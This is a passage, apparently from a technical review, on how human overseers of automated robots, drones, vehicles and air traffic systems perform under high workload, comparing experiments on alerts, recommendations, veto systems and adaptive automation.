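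The evidence for a reversal comes from how participants felt about the work, not from how much they completed. In the simple task, 19 people completed everything when steering and 17 when the robot drove itself. In the complex task, the numbers were 10 and 11. If anything, autonomous driving helped slightly more in the complex task, although differences of one or two people mean very little. The counts are also hard to interpret because Olatunji and colleagues let participants in the autonomous mode switch to steering, and counted a trial as steered if the participant steered for more than half of it.

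In the study by Olatunji and colleagues, three people switched in the simple task and nine in the complex one. Some switched because the robot got stuck or stopped slightly out of position, and others because they were unsure what it was doing. Checking a tap or a plug means turning the robot to face it exactly, and the autonomous mode was better at crossing a room than at fine adjustments. The complex task was harder, but it also needed precise positioning, which the automation did badly, so these results do not show that automation helps less whenever people are busy.

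Autonomous driving is also machine autonomy rather than support for the person overseeing the robot, and each person had only one robot. The experiment is therefore better evidence about sharing control of a robot than about watching a fleet.

*Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) compared monitoring a car with the harder task of monitoring a drone. Eighteen people monitored a simulated car that could be approached from eight positions, or a drone that could be approached from 14 positions at three heights. Up to three vehicles converged on it almost at once, and participants then reported how many there were, where they came from and in what order. Participants had screens alone, screens and a vest that vibrated on the side of the danger, or the vest with the screens off.

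Overall awareness ratings were higher with the vest and lower for the drone. For someone who had both the screens and the vest, losing the vest would lower the average rating by 4.2 points on the road and 5.5 points in the air. The 1.4-point difference suggests that the vest helped slightly more in the harder setting, but the interaction was far from significant (*p* = 0.23), and the test had little chance of detecting an effect of that size.

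Even this hint depends on the choice of measure. Wang and colleagues calculated overall awareness by adding ratings of understanding and available attention and subtracting ratings of how demanding the situation was. A more demanding situation therefore lowers the score even if people understand it just as well. If we look only at the ratings of understanding, losing the vest lowered them by 0.9 points on the road and 0.8 in the air, so the two effects were almost perfectly additive.

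The ratings may also reflect confidence more than knowledge. People rated their overall awareness higher with the vest alone than with the screens alone. They may have been more aware with the vest, since it indicated each approaching vehicle, whereas they had to search the camera views. But feeling a clear signal may also make people overconfident. Wang and colleagues note that this type of questionnaire tracks confidence more closely than tests of what people know.

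They also cite a meta-analysis in which adding touch to other signals improved performance most under high workload. Their own data cannot confirm or contradict this, because participants had no time limit for answering and the analysis used ratings.

### A second task while a vehicle waits

In *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance*, Schrank, Walocha and colleagues (2023) varied workload by giving overseers another task. Their 34 participants had engineering degrees, as German law requires of people who supervise driverless vehicles remotely. A vehicle stopped and sent a request for help because it had misclassified a puddle as an obstacle, a parked car blocked its lane, or the road was closed. The overseer accepted the request and then, depending on the cause, let the vehicle continue, drew a path around the parked car or chose another route.

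In some trials, participants also heard a digit every five seconds and had to say whether it matched the previous one. In a harder version, they compared it with the digit two earlier. All participants had the same displays and recommendations, so the experiment measured the effect of load but not its interaction with support.

The digit task did not significantly affect how quickly participants accepted a request, which took six to eight seconds on average. It did affect how long they took to resolve the request, which was 6.8 seconds longer with the harder digit task than with the easier one. Neither version differed significantly from having no second task, though participants were on average 2.9 seconds faster with the easier version than with no second task.

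The order of the trials probably explains this odd result. Participants always handled the requests without a digit task first, so they had more practice by the time they also had a digit task. That practice would have hidden some of the drop in performance that the digit task caused. The comparison between the two digit tasks is more reliable because Schrank and colleagues varied their order.

That comparison suggests how load might combine with support:

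| Request | Easier digit task | Harder digit task | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the vehicle continue | 29.4 s | 34.0 s | 4.5 s (15%) |
| Draw a path around a parked car | 47.2 s | 54.3 s | 7.1 s (15%) |
| Choose another route | 45.3 s | 54.1 s | 8.7 s (19%) |

The harder digit task added more seconds to longer requests, although this interaction was not significant. The percentage increase was more even across requests. If load generally slows overseers by a similar percentage whatever the request, support that shortens a request will save more seconds when they are busy. For example, halving a 50-second request saves 25 seconds, but if high load makes everything 15% slower, it saves almost 29 seconds, not counting any time saved for other machines in the queue. This is only a projection, because the three requests were different problems rather than the same problem with more or less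 support.

The steady acceptance times may not hold in a working control centre. Each request appeared on the central screen, and participants knew one would come in every trial. They could watch for it while listening to the digits. An overseer already helping one vehicle has to use the same screens to watch for new requests, and may take much longer to notice one.

### Workload as a result of automation

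In the experiments so far, the researchers set at least part of the load. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effects of Shared Autonomy on Cognitive Load and Trust*, measured workload instead. They had 24 people steer a robot arm along a path shown on a screen while tapping a rhythm. The computer blended the person's command with the robot's own:

command = γ × robot's command + (1 − γ) × person's command.

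In the low-autonomy condition, γ was 0 or 0.2, so the person did most of the steering. In the high-autonomy condition, it was 0.6 or 0.8. The tapping task was always present.

With more autonomy, the arm followed the path more accurately, and participants reported less workload and more trust. Their tapping did not clearly improve, and neither did a pupil-based measure of mental effort. Pan and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain which measure best reflects workload. The gain in accuracy is little evidence of how well people steered, because when γ is 0.8, only a fifth of any human error reaches the arm, so accuracy improves even if people steer exactly as before.

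Pan and colleagues tested whether people who reported higher workload also trusted the robot less, and whether this relationship varied with autonomy. They found no clear interaction between workload and autonomy. Because the outcome was trust, designers cannot use this result to predict how losing support would affect a busy overseer's speed or accuracy.

### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement can be explained by which part of the task higher workload made harder and which part the support made easier. In the robot experiment by Bahodi and colleagues, both the larger fleet and the warnings affected the search for a drifting robot, and the estimated contrast was positive. RoboLeader planned routes, but the extra robots mainly added more video for operators to search. The predictive timeline helped people handle waiting drones faster but encouraged them to rework the schedule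 when they had the least time to do so.

A designer can make the same comparison before running a test. Support that points to the right machine should become more useful when an overseer has more machines to watch, and support that shortens each request should become more useful when requests arrive in bursts. Support that offers more options or requires more checking may become less useful when the overseer is busy, because it takes time to use. These expectations still need testing, since none of the seven studies compared different kinds of support across different kinds of load.

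"Load" also covers changes that are hardly comparable. Doubling the number of plan changes adds more of the same work, while the complex task in the apartment required different work. Automation that handles the simple task well may be unsuited to the complex one, and the result will look like an interaction between automation and load. To separate the two explanations, an experiment would have to add more checks of the same kind and, separately, replace easy checks with ones that need finer positioning.

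Differences in measurement explain some of the remaining disagreement. The caregivers' ratings reversed between tasks, but the number of people who finished did not. Second tasks affected how long road vehicles waited for a solution but not how soon someone accepted the request. In the drone experiment, the system with the shortest waits did not have the fewest wrong targets. An operator should give most weight to the measure most directly tied to harm, such as late responses or wrong actions.

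The drone experiment and the hazard study were too small to show that the effects of workload and support are additive. Mitchell and colleagues also trained each person on the support they would use, so their comparison does not cover support that stops during a shift.

| Study | People | Load | Help | Main measures | Interaction of load and help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell and colleagues | 12 | 7 or 13 plan changes, four drones | Table, timeline, predictive timeline or veto system | Score, waiting time, wrong targets | Tested, none significant. Predictive timeline did worst in the busy session |
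| Veitch and colleagues | 32 | One or three ships, 20 or 60 seconds | Decision support or none | Performance in handover and takeover | Separate effects in the summary, no result for ships and support combined |
| Chen and colleagues | 30 | Four or eight robots | Route-planning agent or none | Targets found, mission time, rated workload | Separate effects in the abstract, no result for the combination |
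| Olatunji and colleagues | 20 | Simple or complex task, one robot | Steering or autonomous driving | Ratings, tasks completed | Reversed on some ratings, no clear pattern in tasks completed |
| Wang and colleagues | 18 | Hazards on the road or in the air | Screens, vibrating vest or both | Rated awareness and workload | Tested, none significant |
| Schrank and colleagues | 34 | No second task, an easier one or a harder one | Same for everyone | Time to accept and to resolve a request | Could not be tested |
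| Pan and colleagues | 24 | Measured, not varied | Low or high robot autonomy | Rated workload, trust, tracking accuracy | Not tested for performance. No clear interaction of workload and autonomy on trust |

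## Choosing support that still helps under high load

Every kind of support gives the overseer something new to read and check, so it relieves load only if the reading and checking take less time than the work they replace. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) cites a 1996 finding by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy that an overseer can't simply forget even a fully automated task, because it becomes an extra monitoring task.

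For support that gives advice, the rule is

reading and checking time < share of advice that is correct × time to do the work by hand.

The share of good advice matters because an overseer who rejects a piece of advice still has to do the work. Suppose planning a new route takes 20 seconds by hand, and three in four of the routes a tool proposes are good. The tool then saves time only if reading and checking a route takes less than 15 seconds. If it takes 13, the tool saves an average of 2 seconds per route. An overseer who spends 3 seconds reading each route and approves it without checking saves 17 seconds, but also approves every bad route. Overseers are most tempted to do this when other machines are waiting.

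### Alerts and false alarms

An alert saves the overseer from searching for the machine that needs help, but the overseer still has to look at that machine and decide whether the fault is real. Alerts can miss faults or flag healthy machines.

The form of an alert may matter only under load. In *Auditory–tactile presentation accelerates target detection in a multitasking situation*, people responded to sounds, touches or both together, either as their only task or while doing four simulated piloting tasks. People who were also piloting responded faster to the combined signals than to either signal alone, and the combined signals did not disrupt the piloting. This advantage disappeared when detection was the only task, so a designer who compared the alerts only in a quiet period would have seen no reason to choose the combined version. Combining the signals did not significantly reduce misses,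 though, so it would mainly help where late responses are the problem.

False alarms can outnumber real faults even when an alert system is rarely wrong on any one test. A system that tests each of 12 drones every ten seconds makes 72 tests a minute. If it wrongly flags a healthy drone in 3% of tests, it raises about two false alarms a minute. If there is also one real fault a minute, about two in three alerts are false.

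The effect on waiting times follows from the earlier queueing example, in which an overseer handles a request in 24 seconds without support and 15 seconds with it. Suppose the support is an alert that also shows the likely cause of the fault, and that dismissing a false alarm takes 6 seconds. The overseer can't tell real alerts from false ones before checking them, so both kinds wait in the same queue. If handling times vary at random as before, the mean queue time is

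(real rate × 15² + false rate × 6²)/(1 − utilisation),

with rates per second and times in seconds. Adding the 15 seconds of handling gives the mean time to resolve a real fault.

| | Share of time busy | Mean time to resolve a real fault |
|---|---|---|
| One fault a minute, no alerts | 40% | 40 s |
| One fault and two false alarms a minute | 45% | 24 s |
| Two faults a minute, no alerts | 80% | 120 s |
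| Two faults and two false alarms a minute | 70% | 44 s |
| Two faults and four false alarms a minute | 90% | 114 s |

Each alert to a real fault saves the overseer 9 seconds of work, the time it takes to handle one and a half false alarms. In the quiet period there are two false alarms per fault, so the alerts add to the overseer's work even though they speed up the response.

The effect of losing the alerts in the busy period depends on where the extra faults come from. If the same 12 drones fly a harder mission, the false alarms may stay at two a minute. Losing the alerts then adds 76 seconds in the busy period and 16 in the quiet one, an interaction contrast of +60 seconds. If the operator doubles the fleet to 24 drones, the false alarms also double, to four a minute. Losing the alerts then adds only 6 seconds in the busy period, and the contrast is −10 seconds. A fifth false alarm each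 minute would use up the overseer's remaining spare time, and the queue would keep growing.

This calculation leaves out the time before anyone notices a fault, which good alerts would shorten. It also assumes that overseers keep checking alerts that are usually false. They may start to check these alerts late or ignore them, and they would then take longer to respond to real faults than the table shows.

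Making an alert less sensitive reduces false alarms, but the alert will then miss more faults. Griffiths and colleagues tested a lower-degree system with the opposite trade-off in simulated air traffic control. It highlighted 24 pairs of aircraft on course for a conflict and 18 that would pass close but safely, so more than two in five of these highlights needed no action. Participants using it tried to separate aircraft that were not in conflict more often than those using the higher-degree system did.

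### Sorted information

Sorted information, such as a list of machines in order of urgency, saves the overseer from comparing machines to decide which to help first. The order matters only when at least two requests are waiting, which in the queueing example without support happens 6% of the time in quiet periods and 51% in busy ones. A good order therefore helps much more at peak load. If a 60-second job and a 10-second job are both waiting, doing the short one first cuts their average completion time from 65 seconds to 40. The list should still account for deadlines, or a drone that is low on fuel may wait behind several quick jobs.

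The overseer has to look at machines near the bottom of the list to check the order. A ranking error may do no harm in a quiet period, when the overseer reaches every machine eventually. At peak load the overseer may never get past the first few, so a machine in seventh place with a serious fault could wait until the peak ends. One remedy is to move machines up the list as they wait. Adding more information to the list can make things worse, as the forecast of busy periods did in Mitchell and colleagues' drone experiment.

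### Recommendations, reasons and confidence

With a recommendation, the overseer doesn't have to find a solution, but checking the recommendation can take almost as long as finding one if the tool gives only its answer, because the overseer has to repeat the reasoning. Designers can shorten the check by showing the reasons for the recommendation, which researchers call transparency, or by showing the tool's estimate of how likely the recommendation is to be correct.

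*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) tested two versions of a tool that recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles. In 200 simulated missions, 131 students chose between the vehicles by comparing their travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The tool's recommendation was right 75% of the time. In half the missions, the tool showed only how it had weighed these three qualities. In the other half, it also showed which conditions, such as rain, it had included and their predicted effect on each vehicle.

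With the fuller reasons, participants judged the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported lower workload. The extra reading therefore saved more time and effort than it took, presumably because participants no longer had to work out the effects of the conditions themselves. Fuller reasons may also have a drawback. In two earlier experiments that the paper describes, they mainly helped people accept correct advice, did less to help them reject wrong advice, and made people more inclined to agree with the tool in general.

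Half of the students also saw whether the tool was "somewhat" or "highly" confident. This did not improve their overall performance. They rejected more of the wrong advice when the tool's confidence was lower, but they also rejected more of the correct advice and took longer to decide.

Confidence information might be more useful to a busier overseer. Suppose 25 of 100 recommendations are wrong, and 20 of those errors are among the 50 recommendations that the tool marks as less certain. An overseer with time to check only 50 would catch about 12 errors by choosing at random, and 20 by checking the less certain ones. An overseer with time to check all 100 can catch every error without the markings. The students had up to 25 seconds per mission and no other task, so they were more like the second overseer. The experiment did not test confidence information at peak load, when it might help most.

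Reasons can also encourage over-reliance if they are hard to interpret. In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) had people supervise a convoy of three vehicles with a software agent that suggested new routes. In one experiment, participants had information only about their current route. Seeing the agent's reasons made them less complacent, but additional information that made the situation ambiguous made them more complacent and lowered their performance. In a second experiment, participants also had information about the suggested route, and the agent's reasons had little effect on complacency. Reasons may matter most when the overseer has no other way to judge the advice.

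Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments and found that transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance without adding workload. They drew this conclusion for people who respond to a machine's proposals or supervise it, but not for people who only monitor it. Results also varied with the task and with how well the display combined the machine's reasons with the information people were already using. A panel of reasons on a separate screen could take a busy overseer more time than it saves.

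### Automatic action with a veto

A system that acts automatically but allows a veto takes over both choosing a solution and carrying it out. The overseer has to check each action before the veto period ends, or a wrong action will go ahead. If the system instead waits for approval, a late overseer delays the machine or AI agent but does not let a wrong action through.

A veto can exist on paper and still be out of reach at peak load. In the simple queueing model, the chance that a request waits longer than *t* before the overseer starts on it is

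utilisation × *e*^(−spare capacity × *t*).

Suppose the veto period is 30 seconds, as in the drone experiment, and the overseer takes proposed actions in turn with other requests. If each request took 15 seconds to handle, the period would end before the overseer had looked at the action in 6% of cases at one request a minute and 18% at two. If each took 24 seconds, the share at two requests a minute would be 62%. An overseer could look at proposed actions first, but then every other machine would wait longer. For actions that nobody can undo, such as firing a weapon, it is safer for the system to wait for approval.

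Sharing control with automation may also slow people down when they need to take over again. *Effects of human–automation authority allocation on multitasking* (2026) compared two ways of dividing authority between people and automation in an experiment with 69 participants. Shared authority led to better performance when workload rose, but the other arrangement caused less fatigue and led to better performance when workload fell. Shared authority also created conflict between people and the automation and delayed people's return to the task. A designer who tested only the start of a workload peak would see the better performance but not the delay.

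### Why high load increases both the value and the danger

As the queueing example showed, each second that support saves is worth more under high load. Over-reliance is also more dangerous then, because the overseer gets more advice and has less time to check it. Suppose a tenth of all recommendations are wrong. In a quiet hour with 60 recommendations, an overseer who checks 90% of them lets through 0.6 errors on average. In a busy hour with 120 recommendations, an overseer who checks only half lets through six, which is ten times as many errors from twice as many recommendations.

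*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. Forty people flew a simulated aircraft in four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between the two levels every ten minutes for the others.

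When people also had to steer and manage fuel for about 20 minutes or more, those whose automation had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than those whose automation varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently and the reliability pattern made no difference, though detection was so good that a small difference might not have shown. Complacency therefore appeared when people had both other work and automation with constant reliability. For a designer, the larger warning is that people who monitor very well when it is their only task can miss failures once they have other tasks too.

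People do not always depend on automation more when they are busier. In *Overload and automation-dependence in a multi-UAS simulation* (Lin, Matthews and colleagues, 2019), 101 students controlled several simulated drones on two surveillance tasks. The levels of demand and automation varied between groups. Higher demand worsened performance and increased both distress and reported workload. A higher level of automation made participants depend on it more but did not lower their workload.

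Participants in Lin and colleagues' study relied less on the automation under high demand, even though it was fairly reliable and the researchers had expected them to rely on it more to save effort. Those who scored high on conscientiousness were especially likely to override the automation when demand was high, apparently because they wanted to take charge. This is hard to explain by limited attention alone, and it supports the strategy theories described earlier. An overseer may therefore override good support when it would save the most time.

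In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) found a third pattern among 17 Army aviators, who did four aviation tasks at once in trials of about five minutes. Participants could turn on automation for any task at any time, and they received a prompt to do so if their performance on that task dropped too far.

The aviators were more likely to follow a prompt when they reported higher workload, with ratings averaging 20.8 when they followed one and 15.9 when they didn't. Whether they turned on automation without a prompt depended mostly on the task. They did so in 59 of 68 cases for managing resources and 51 of 68 for tracking a target, but in only about a third of cases for communications and system monitoring. Their answers to trust questionnaires did not predict how much they used the automation, so designers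 can't use such questionnaires to identify who will over-rely on it.

Task scores rose by about one point for every ten-percentage-point increase in the time automation was on, but reported workload did not fall. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept monitoring the automation even when it was working, which would mean that checking used up the effort they had saved. The higher scores partly reflect the automation's own work, as with the robot arm that Pan and colleagues studied.

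The aviators also used automation about as much when it was 70% reliable as when it was 90% reliable. *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?* suggests that busy people may stop tracking how well automation performs and rely on their earlier judgement, which could explain this result. The paper's experiment involved only one task, so it did not test the idea. Five minutes may also have been too short for the aviators to notice the difference in reliability, and it was certainly too short to reproduce the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues saw after 20 minutes.

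The three experiments measured different things, which explains some of the disagreement. Parasuraman and colleagues measured whether people caught the automation's failures, Lin and colleagues measured how much people depended on its decisions, and Ranes and colleagues measured whether people turned it on. A busy overseer might override one recommendation out of a sense of duty and fail to notice another error. The difficulty of the judgement may also matter. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, people categorising shapes sought help more often on difficult judgements, and the help influenced them more. Unreliable help could make their performance worse. A test at peak load should therefore count both the wrong advice that overseers accept and the correct advice that they reject.

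### Whether a higher degree of automation makes failures costlier

Support that does more of the work saves overseers more time, but they may cope worse when it fails. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found this trade-off in their meta-analysis, described in the first section. Researchers call it the lumberjack effect, after the saying that higher trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that people with little to do become less engaged, take in less information about the automated task and lose situation awareness. The effect should be strongest when automation moves from helping people understand a situation to deciding or acting for them.

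Jamieson and Skraaning dispute that the trade-off applies to complex work. They did not find it in data from a realistic process-control simulation. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test. They objected to the choice of automation and the lack of a measure of routine performance, and thought the sample might have been too small. They also argued that the operators' own ratings supported the effect.

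A small experiment that finds no effect can't rule out a large effect, as the earlier sample-size calculations show. But laboratory experiments with students can't establish how much an automation failure would slow an experienced operator, who has other instruments and years of practice without the automation. A designer should treat the trade-off as a likely risk and measure its size in the actual workplace.

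The air traffic experiment by Griffiths and colleagues partially supports the lumberjack effect. Participants took 12.1 seconds longer to resolve conflicts missed by the higher-degree system than conflicts missed by the lower-degree system. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published test, is roughly 5 to 19 seconds. The groups did not differ significantly in how many missed conflicts they resolved, and workload was slightly but not significantly lower with the higher-degree system. As in the robot experiment, the response times leave out problems that nobody handled. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, so the experiment can't show whether losing it caused the delay.

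It also reports that when participants' workload ratings rose one point above their own average on a ten-point scale, the odds that they would resolve a missed conflict fell by a factor of 1.75. Someone who normally resolves 80% of missed conflicts would resolve about 70% after a one-point rise and 57% after a two-point rise. Allowing this relationship to differ between the two systems did not improve the predictions, so the data give no sign that high workload makes failures of a higher-degree system especially hard to recover from.

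This is weaker evidence than a direct test of load, because Griffiths and colleagues measured how busy people felt rather than varying the traffic. Something else, such as a gradual loss of concentration, may have made people both feel busier and miss more conflicts. An earlier experiment by the same team, with 102 people using the higher-degree system, found no effect of workload.

The 12-second delay should also be compared with the time the higher-degree system saves when it works. Both systems in the experiment failed on one conflict in five. Over 100 conflicts, 20 failures would add 242 seconds, so the higher-degree system would need to save about 3 seconds on each of the other 80 to break even. If it failed once in 100 conflicts, it would need to save only about an eighth of a second on each of the other 99. But total time is a poor basis for choosing between the two systems, because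 a long delay at one failure may cause an accident, which small time savings elsewhere would not make up for.

A designer might combine the two systems, so that one resolves conflicts automatically and the other still highlights them. According to *The Impact of Lower Degree Automation Reliability on Higher Degree Automation Failure* (2025), this could help when the automatic system fails and the highlighting remains reliable, but do harm if the highlighting fails too. The benefit therefore depends largely on whether the two systems share a cause of failure. If each independently misses 5% of conflicts, both will miss only 1 conflict in 400. But if both rely on the same faulty sensor, they may miss exactly the same conflicts, and an overseer who sees no highlight has an extra reason to believe that nothing is wrong.

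### A procedure for choosing support

*Mapping the Human Performance Envelope Through Multivariate Information Transfer* is a useful starting point for a test. Participants directed heavy simulated air traffic, averaging more than 15 aircraft at a time, with up to three conflicts to solve at once. For the first eight minutes, they had extra tools, including one that resolved conflicts by slightly changing aircraft speeds. For the next eight, they had only the tools controllers normally have. In the last eight, the extra tools returned, but with malfunctions.

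These phases show how people perform at peak load when support works, when it is absent and when it fails. A designer using them to compare candidate systems should vary the order of the phases between people, because the malfunctions always came last, when participants had the most practice and were probably also the most tired. The phases should also be longer, since complacency took about 20 minutes to develop in the experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues.

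The test should cover the range of tools and people at the real post. An overseer may have one display that is nearly always right and another that is often wrong. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019) recreated this situation in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, where 96 people monitored displays that were 70%, 85% and 95% reliable, under low and high workload. People also differ in how well they handle several tasks at once. *How Multi-Tasking Ability Impacts Performance, Workload, Situation Awareness, Stress and Trust* (2026) investigates whether this ability changes the benefits and drawbacks of supervising imperfect automation in simulated air traffic control. Until designers know whether it does at their own post, they should not test only their best multitaskers.

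1. Watch overseers at peak load without the new support. Measure how much time they spend searching, choosing what to do first, finding solutions and carrying them out. Consider only support that shortens one of the longest parts.
2. Time how long overseers take to read and check each candidate's output, both when it is right and when it is wrong. Count false alarms with the largest fleet the post will have. Drop any candidate that takes more time than it saves.
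3. Test the remaining candidates at peak load while they are working, absent and failing without notice. Before a failure, give overseers at least 20 minutes of normal operation.
4. Match the failure to the support. For alerts, include a missed fault and a burst of false alarms. For a sorted list, put an urgent machine near the bottom. For recommendations, include a wrong answer that looks plausible. For a veto system, start a wrong action while the overseer is busy with another machine.
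5. Score the responses as in the earlier pass-or-fail protocol, but count accepted errors and rejected correct advice separately.
6. Set a minimum level of performance for each condition, and choose only among candidates that meet all of them.

Setting a minimum performance level for each condition prevents a good average from hiding a dangerous failure. Suppose a designer is choosing between alerts and automatic action with a veto, and each fails during 1% of peak hours.

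| Events handled correctly in time at peak load | Alerts | Automatic action with a veto |
|---|---|---|
| Support working | 94% | 98% |
| Support failing | 85% | 60% |
| Average over all peak hours | 93.9% | 97.6% |

The veto system has the better average, but when it fails, overseers handle only 60% of events correctly. If the post must handle at least 80% correctly even during a failure, only the alerts qualify. The designer could still choose the veto system if a separate monitor quickly detected its failures and called in a second overseer, but this arrangement would have to meet the 80% minimum when tested at peak load.

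## Changing the amount of support as load rises

If support matters most at peak load, a designer might switch it on only then. Researchers call this adaptive automation when the system makes the change and adaptable automation when the overseer does (*EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support*, 2022). Designers hope to relieve busy overseers without leaving them bored or out of practice in quiet periods.

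A positive interaction contrast is not enough to justify reducing support when load is low. In the queueing example, losing support makes machines wait 90 seconds longer in busy periods and 20 seconds longer in quiet ones. Switching support off in quiet periods therefore adds 20 seconds to the wait for each request, with no benefit unless working without support helps the overseer or the support itself does some harm.

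### The control loop

Heard, Fortune and Adams (2020) describe a complete adaptive system in *SAHRTA*. It ran on a simulation of supervising a remotely piloted aircraft, with four tasks on separate screens around a room.

1. **Estimate load.** A chest strap and a microphone recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds, neural networks turned the last 30 seconds of data into an estimate of the person's workload.
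2. **Compare it with a threshold.** The system acted if three estimates in a row indicated overload, or if it predicted that performance in the next minute would fall below 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. **Change the support.** It took over every task the person was not working on.
4. **Tell the overseer.** An icon on each automated task's screen turned green.
5. **Change back.** It returned the tasks after three estimates of underload in a row, or when predicted performance rose above 0.85.

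After a sudden rise in load, new data takes 15 seconds to fill half of the 30-second window. If the estimate crosses the threshold then, the third estimate comes 10 seconds later, so support starts about 25 seconds after the rise.

### What should trigger the change

| Trigger | Delay | Likely errors | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events, such as requests per minute | Short, or none if the events are scheduled | Misses unforeseen events and differences between people | None |
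| Performance | Must wait for mistakes or slow responses | Unreliable when based on few events | Low, unless it needs an extra task |
| Bodily signals | Seconds to minutes | Mistakes other causes, such as exertion, for load | Needs sensors on or aimed at the person |
| The overseer's request | Until the overseer notices the need and has time to act | Busy people may ask late or not at all | Adds a decision at the busiest time |

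Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009), in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, point out that event triggers work only if designers foresee the events, and don't account for how well the person is coping. Performance triggers account for this but can be inaccurate. Suppose support starts if an overseer notices fewer than two of four changes on a map. Someone who notices 30% of changes in the long run would pass this check 35% of the time, and someone who notices 60% would fail it 18% of the time. Basing the check on more changes would make both errors less common, but the check would take longer.

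Bodily signals can be measured continuously, but they vary between people. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, trained a classifier on the pupil size and heart rate variability of 13 people and tested it on four others. It recognised 96% of high-load moments but only 55% of low-load ones, so it would have turned on support in nearly half of the low-load moments. A single figure for workload also doesn't show what kind of help a person needs. Someone talking on the radio may need a visual alert, but Fortune, Adams and Heard (2025), in *Robust Speech-Workload Estimation for Intelligent Human-Robot Systems*, note that few existing systems estimate the load from speech or run in real time.

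Designers can combine triggers. For example, a system can start support quickly when incoming requests rise, and also start it when performance drops, in case an overseer is struggling for other reasons.

### An experiment with constant and adaptive support

Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser asked people to supervise a simulated drone and a ground robot in five-minute missions. Participants identified targets in the drone's video, helped the robot when it stopped, answered radio calls and pressed a key when an icon moved on the map.

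In a first experiment without automation, 16 people noticed 13% of the icon movements that coincided with a flashing request from the robot and 35% of the others. When the drone had 20 targets instead of 10, the share of these other movements that people noticed fell from 42% to 28%. The number of movements a person noticed was therefore a plausible trigger for changing the amount of support, though it could hardly fall further once the robot's request was flashing.

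In the main experiment, another 16 people each completed 12 missions. The support, a system that identified the drone's targets, was never available in one condition. In the constant condition, it started halfway through every mission. In the adaptive condition, it started halfway only if the person had noticed fewer than two of the first four icon movements. Participants had to pick out the calls addressed to them, which were four of 20 under high load and 16 of 20 under low load.

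| Second half of the mission | No support | Constant | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Icon movements noticed | 22.6% | 42.9% | 57.8% |
| Questions about the situation answered correctly | 29.7% | 58.2% | 65.6% |
| Workload rating for the mission (0 to 100) | 42.5 | 32.5 | 23.8 |

Both adaptive and constant support were clearly better than no support. Adaptive support also did better than constant support on icon movements and workload, but its advantage on the questions was not significant. Parasuraman and colleagues conclude that giving people support when they needed it helped.

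The design makes it doubtful that matching support to need explains the 15-point difference. Under high load, every participant in the adaptive condition received the support, at the same moment as in the constant condition. Under low load, they went without it in only four of 32 missions. The two conditions were therefore identical in 60 of 64 missions, and excluding the participants who had gone without support did not change the results. Most of the difference must have another cause, which the experiment does not identify.

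The researchers also expected adaptive support to help more under high load, but found no significant interaction. The support identified targets, while the extra load came from the radio. As in the RoboLeader experiment, the support relieved a different task from the one that got harder. Once on, the support stayed on until the mission ended, so the experiment did not test turning it off again.

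### Two systems that responded to workload

Heard and colleagues tested their full loop with 18 people in a 52.5-minute session that moved between underload, normal load and overload. Ten people worked without the system. The other eight each used two of its three versions, one in each half of the session. One version automated tasks, and another changed how people and machines communicated, for example by letting participants answer radio requests by voice instead of with a mouse. The third did both.

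| | Underload | Normal load | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms corrected in time, no adaptation | 69% | 79% | 60% |
| Alarms corrected in time, tasks automated | 100% | 94% | 85% |
| Alarms corrected in time, communication changed | 92% | 99% | 76% |
| Alarms corrected in time, both | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Workload rating (6 to 30), no adaptation | 8.6 | 14.1 | 18.7 |
| Workload rating, any adaptation | 9.1 | 14.1 | 15.2 |

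Adaptation lowered the ratings significantly only in overload, which fits the idea that support helps most at peak load. But it improved alarm correction more in underload. Automating tasks raised the share of alarms corrected by 31 percentage points in underload and 25 in overload, and changing the communication raised it by 23 and 16. The system used sounds to draw underloaded participants' attention to alarms, which may explain the larger gains there. An ordinary alert that is always on might have worked as well, but the experiment did not test one.

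In overload, people with both kinds of adaptation kept the fuel tanks at the right level least often, 61% of the time, compared with 68% without adaptation, 93% with automated tasks and 99% with changed communication. Only about four people used each of the last two versions, so the result is a reason to test combinations but doesn't show that they do harm.

Rauffet used five levels of estimated workload in a 20-minute simulation of a drone swarm searching for hostile vehicles. At level 4, the system highlighted unread messages and areas without drones. At level 5, it also marked reported vehicles on the map, sent drones to empty areas and carried out inspections. The 24 people who had this support spent significantly less time at level 4 than 22 people in an earlier experiment without it. Time at level 5 did not differ significantly between the two groups.

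One possible reason is that the support created work, since each vehicle participants detected gave them more to do. They detected more vehicles and dealt with more messages in time, but did not neutralise significantly more vehicles.

The drop at level 4 is also hard to interpret because the workload estimate combined task demands and pupil size with performance and how closely people followed instructions. Reminders to follow instructions can lower the estimate without making the work feel easier. The estimate correlated only moderately (0.53) with people's own ratings.

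### Who makes the change

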